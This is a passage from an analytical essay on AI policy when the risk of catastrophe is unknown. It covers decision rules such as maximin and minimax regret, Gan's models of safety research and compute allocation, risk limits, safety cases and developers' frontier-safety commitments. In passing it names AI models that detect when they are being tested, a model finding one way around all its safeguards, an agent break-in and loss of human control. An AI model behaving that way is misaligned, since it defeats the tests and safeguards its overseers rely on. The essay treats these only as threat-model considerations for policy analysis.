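| Build now | 0 | 1,044 | 1,000 |
| Delay, then build | 20 | 444 | 400 |
| Delay, then build only if the tests are passed | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Never build | 100 | 44 | 0 |

Adding the tests makes delay better in one future and worse in none. Delaying with tests does badly only if alignment is hard and the tests miss it. It is better than never building if the probability of that future is below one in ten, and worse if the probability is above one in six. Between those values, which policy is better depends on how likely the other two futures are.

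Her range for alignment being hard is 5% to 30%, and with the original three options she could, under maximality, either delay or never build. If she thinks the tests would miss at most a third of the hard cases, the probability of the bad future is at most 10%, and delaying with tests is now the best policy across her whole range. He would choose it too. They still disagree about how likely alignment is to be hard, but they can act without settling that. They do have to agree that the tests would miss at most a third of the hard cases, which would be much harder to believe if the model could detect when people are testing it. A fuller analysis would also include futures in which the delay sets off a race.

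### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

A robust policy usually includes signals for when the government should change course. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. People can agree on such signals even if they disagree about how likely the signals are to appear.

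But a signal is useful only if it comes early enough. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, which proposes applying robust decision making to AI, warns that where governments and companies keep what they know secret, a signal may become visible only when it is already time to react. AI could also advance too quickly for a signal to help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses other people's judgments to build a scenario in which AI progresses in 18 months from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every intellectual task. AI reaches the halfway point on Gan's scale of capability after about 15 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A government that waited for the halfway point before starting safety research would have only about three months to do it.

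### What has been modelled for advanced AI

Researchers have rarely applied such methods to advanced AI. The proposal's author knew of nobody using the method in AI governance. Climate researchers are much further ahead because they already have many competing models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes the best policy for each of 100 possible states of the world and chooses among them by minimax regret. It finds that allowing for uncertainty about the models favours faster cuts in emissions.

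Gan's paper is the closest example for AI. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. The government wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and ensure that no advance comes more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Gan asks how low its productivity could be before the government can't meet both goals, rather than assigning probabilities to it.

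Without any safety research, the danger from operating the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, including 18 of normal development and 12 of permitted delay. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed figure, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay.

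Gan also describes a policy that works whenever productivity is at least 69% of that figure. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops AI at the usual pace while putting all its spare computing power into safety. At 69%, this policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Developing AI at full speed leaves a 75% probability with the originally assumed productivity. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. The government therefore needs good evidence that productivity is above 69%, but not an exact figure. Gan has not shown whether any policy would work between 57% and 69%.

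A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division of computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. Among the policies tested, committing early has little downside unless safety research also makes AI more capable. Moving computing power from customers to safety, especially at the start, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%, and the conditions under which taking computing power from customers requires the smaller sacrifice stay the same. People who disagree about the risk can therefore agree on where to find the computing power for safety research.

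Both papers use a single account of how AI develops, in which a company follows the rules. Lempert and colleagues would also vary that account. For example, if the most dangerous failures stay hidden until a system is powerful, safety research on earlier systems might not reduce the danger at a steady rate. Changing the productivity figure in Gan's model would not show this.

### Guarding against the worst case

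A government could skip the modelling and choose the policy with the least bad worst case. In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this is generally a poor rule for regulation, but he describes four situations in which eliminating the worst case may make sense. The worst case may be terrible and fairly likely, or unlikely but so terrible that preventing it is worth the cost on average. The probability distribution may have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than one would expect. Or regulators may face Knightian uncertainty, where they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

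In the first two situations, the case for precaution is ordinary expected utility with a very bad outcome, so it doesn't require maximin, but it does require at least a rough probability. The third also requires a view about how probabilities are distributed. The argument for precaution works without such a view only in the fourth situation, which seems to describe alignment well if she is right that nobody can measure the risk.

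Sunstein also warns that precautions can have high costs, and that preventing a disaster may also prevent something extraordinarily good, the probability of which may be just as uncertain. Advanced AI is an obvious example, though maximin need not favour caution about it if, as Bostrom argues, a world without advanced AI is also dangerous. The case for maximin is strongest where a precaution gives up little, so it is much stronger for keeping an untested system off the internet for a month than for never building it.

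Some advice that sounds like maximin prepares for the worst case without letting it decide everything else. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends preparing for severe events and being ready to change plans, but also taking practical steps that make the country more competitive.

### Measures that help whatever the risk is

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, develops this approach. It describes the future they consider most typical, in which people and organisations remain in control of AI, but gives no probabilities. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarises their advice as saying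 that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal and rely mainly on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI will make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* lists 23 specific measures in a similar spirit, including whistleblower protection, incident reporting and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that would advise officials and AI companies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents the same list and adds that if slowing down becomes necessary, governments should specify thresholds for severe risk and act if companies cross them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, similarly advise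 governments to avoid regulating too much now while learning how to regulate well later.

These measures require much less agreement about the risk, but still some. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Spending $84 million is then worthwhile if it lowers the catastrophe's probability by at least one in 120,000, even if it does nothing else. An optimist could easily accept that, and so could she without narrowing her range.

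However, requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible can exclude too much. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 if alignment would otherwise fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's test rejects it because it is a waste if the risk is negligible, but it is worth adopting at any probability of failure above 2%. Its expected gain is between 1.5 and 14 units under every function in her credal set, and he expects it to gain 4, so neither of them would give it up because someone else thinks the risk is zero.

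A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay made the related objection that if probabilities of catastrophe are as unreliable as they say, they can't confidently claim that restricting AI would make catastrophe more likely. The reader accepted policies that help when the risk is low, but asked whether they should also help when it is high. I think the reader is right. Narayanan and Kapoor can still object that restrictions limit people's freedom and have known drawbacks, but they need separate argument and evidence to show that restrictions increase the danger.

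The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, objects to another part of their approach in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that governments should not give some risks less attention by classing them as "speculative", and that they should prepare even for risks that are not immediate. Some preparations take years, so a government that waits until the danger is clear may start too late. Resilience has a similar limit. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses four intermediate scenarios with different costs from AI accidents to argue that more resilient countries will gain an advantage. That is a good reason to prepare for accidents a country can recover from, but resilience cannot help if an accident kills everyone.

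Governments can also examine what rival policy proposals assume and act on the assumptions they share, as CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* recommends. For example, if both a pause and a licensing system would require officials to know who is training large models, a government can start collecting that information before it chooses between them.

### Putting a limit on the risk

A lawmaker may prefer to write a number into the law. According to Gan, *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's tentative proposals for reducing existential risk, gives as an example a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Because this risk accumulates, a company that stayed exactly at the limit for a year would have about an 11% probability of causing a catastrophe. With three such companies, the probability that at least one did would be about 30%,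 if their risks were independent.

Showing that a company is below the limit is even harder. From observation alone, assessors would need about 25 years without a catastrophe to reject a monthly risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The system would have to stay the same throughout, but it may change every few months. Assessors therefore have to estimate the risk from tests, theories and judgment, and they face the same problems as anyone else who gives a probability of catastrophe.

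*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that assessors need both detailed scenarios and numerical estimates. Without scenarios, they may overlook important ways for things to go wrong, and they need numbers to compare safeguards. Assessors could follow this advice for a break-in by AI agents, because they can test most of the steps. It could be harder to follow for the permanent loss of human control, where the crucial steps may be ones that nobody has observed.

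The delay that a fixed limit requires also depends on a company's probability of catastrophe. Gan's 17 months of safety research assumed a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. If that probability were 10%, and the ceiling and the productivity of research stayed the same, Gan's formula would give only about 6 months. Gan avoids this by lowering the ceiling along with the estimated risk. A legislature that writes a 1% limit into law can't adjust it in this way. Two assessors who apply that limit may therefore require very different delays if their probabilities differ.

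Even so, a limit has an advantage over an informal judgment, because people can see how much risk the government has accepted and argue about it. She could use a limit too, by requiring the top of an assessor's range to be below it. That would be stricter than applying the limit to a single estimate, and for a range as wide as hers it might amount to a ban.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

AI developers have had to set policies without an agreed probability that alignment will fail. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the AI company Anthropic described three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient to prevent catastrophe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, alignment is essentially impossible, and nobody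 should build very advanced AI.

Anthropic explained what it would do in each scenario without assigning probabilities to them. If alignment turned out to be easy, it could concentrate on misuse and on helping society adapt. In the intermediate case, its safety research would matter most. In the pessimistic case, it would try to warn the world and provide evidence that the danger could not be controlled. It also said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not.

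This plan resembles robust decision making because it covers several futures and what should change in each. But Anthropic continued to build advanced models while the pessimistic scenario remained possible. Under maximin, with "never build" worth 0, it would have stopped. Its choice makes sense only if it thought the pessimistic scenario was unlikely enough, or that stopping alone would do little good because other companies would carry on. Both are judgments about probability, since the second depends on what competitors would probably do.

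Later in 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had weakened that promise, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its decision to pause now depended on its position in the race as well as on the danger. Later that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the whole industry. Gan notes that he thought this could provide an extra year or two for alignment and testing.

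### When OpenAI could not rule out a danger

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It restricted the model and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. In September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

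The August decision did not require OpenAI to show that the capability was probably there, so it was based on what Lohn calls Plausibility, not Belief. But nobody can rule out a danger completely, so the rule still needs a threshold for how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and runs a test that would detect it four times in five and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability is still about 8%. Whether that is low enough to count as ruling out the danger depends on how much the developer would lose if it were wrong.

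If releasing a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, restriction is better whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 2%. The developer should therefore restrict the model at 8%, and would do the same at 3% or 20%. People whose estimates differ but are all above 2% could agree on this decision, because restricting one model for a while does little damage compared with the harm it might prevent. This reasoning is harder to apply to stopping AI development for decades, which would have much larger and more uncertain downsides.

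### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before they train the most advanced, or frontier, systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. For example, a developer might argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would contain it if it tried. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, rather than a regulator having to show that it is dangerous.

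Making the case before training rather than before release seems sensible after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents. It is also harder, because the model does not exist yet and the developer has to use evidence from earlier models to predict what the new one will be able to do and whether the safeguards will work on it.

Regulators also need a standard for "safe enough". Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards, each of which fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in 8,000 attempts. But if there is a 1% chance that the model has found a single way around all of them, the risk that all three fail is at least 1%, however well each safeguard did in its own tests. A regulator who approves the developer's safety case has in effect accepted some probability of that shared failure, whether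 or not the case gives a figure. The regulator could ask for the case to hold under every probability that can't be ruled out, or could judge it by a best estimate.

The AI Futures Project judged that having outside assessors review safety cases, with a government limit on risk, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan used this judgment to set the productivity of safety research in a scenario model, so the model can't be used to confirm that safety cases would have this effect.

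### Acting before the evidence is firm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. The report does not resolve this with a single probability of catastrophe, and it leaves the choice of policy to governments. It describes how developers can combine imperfect safeguards so that they do not depend on any one of them, and how societies can become more resilient.

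The first edition, published in January 2025, mentioned two ways to make the dilemma less severe. Developers and governments can agree on safeguards that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, or they can require evidence of safety before a model's release. When there is no clear evidence either way, the first approach lets development continue until someone finds a warning sign, while the second stops it until someone can show that the system is safe enough. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments using AI themselves take a position in between, by attaching conditions to its use and continuing to revise them, without relying on any one forecast of progress to 2030.
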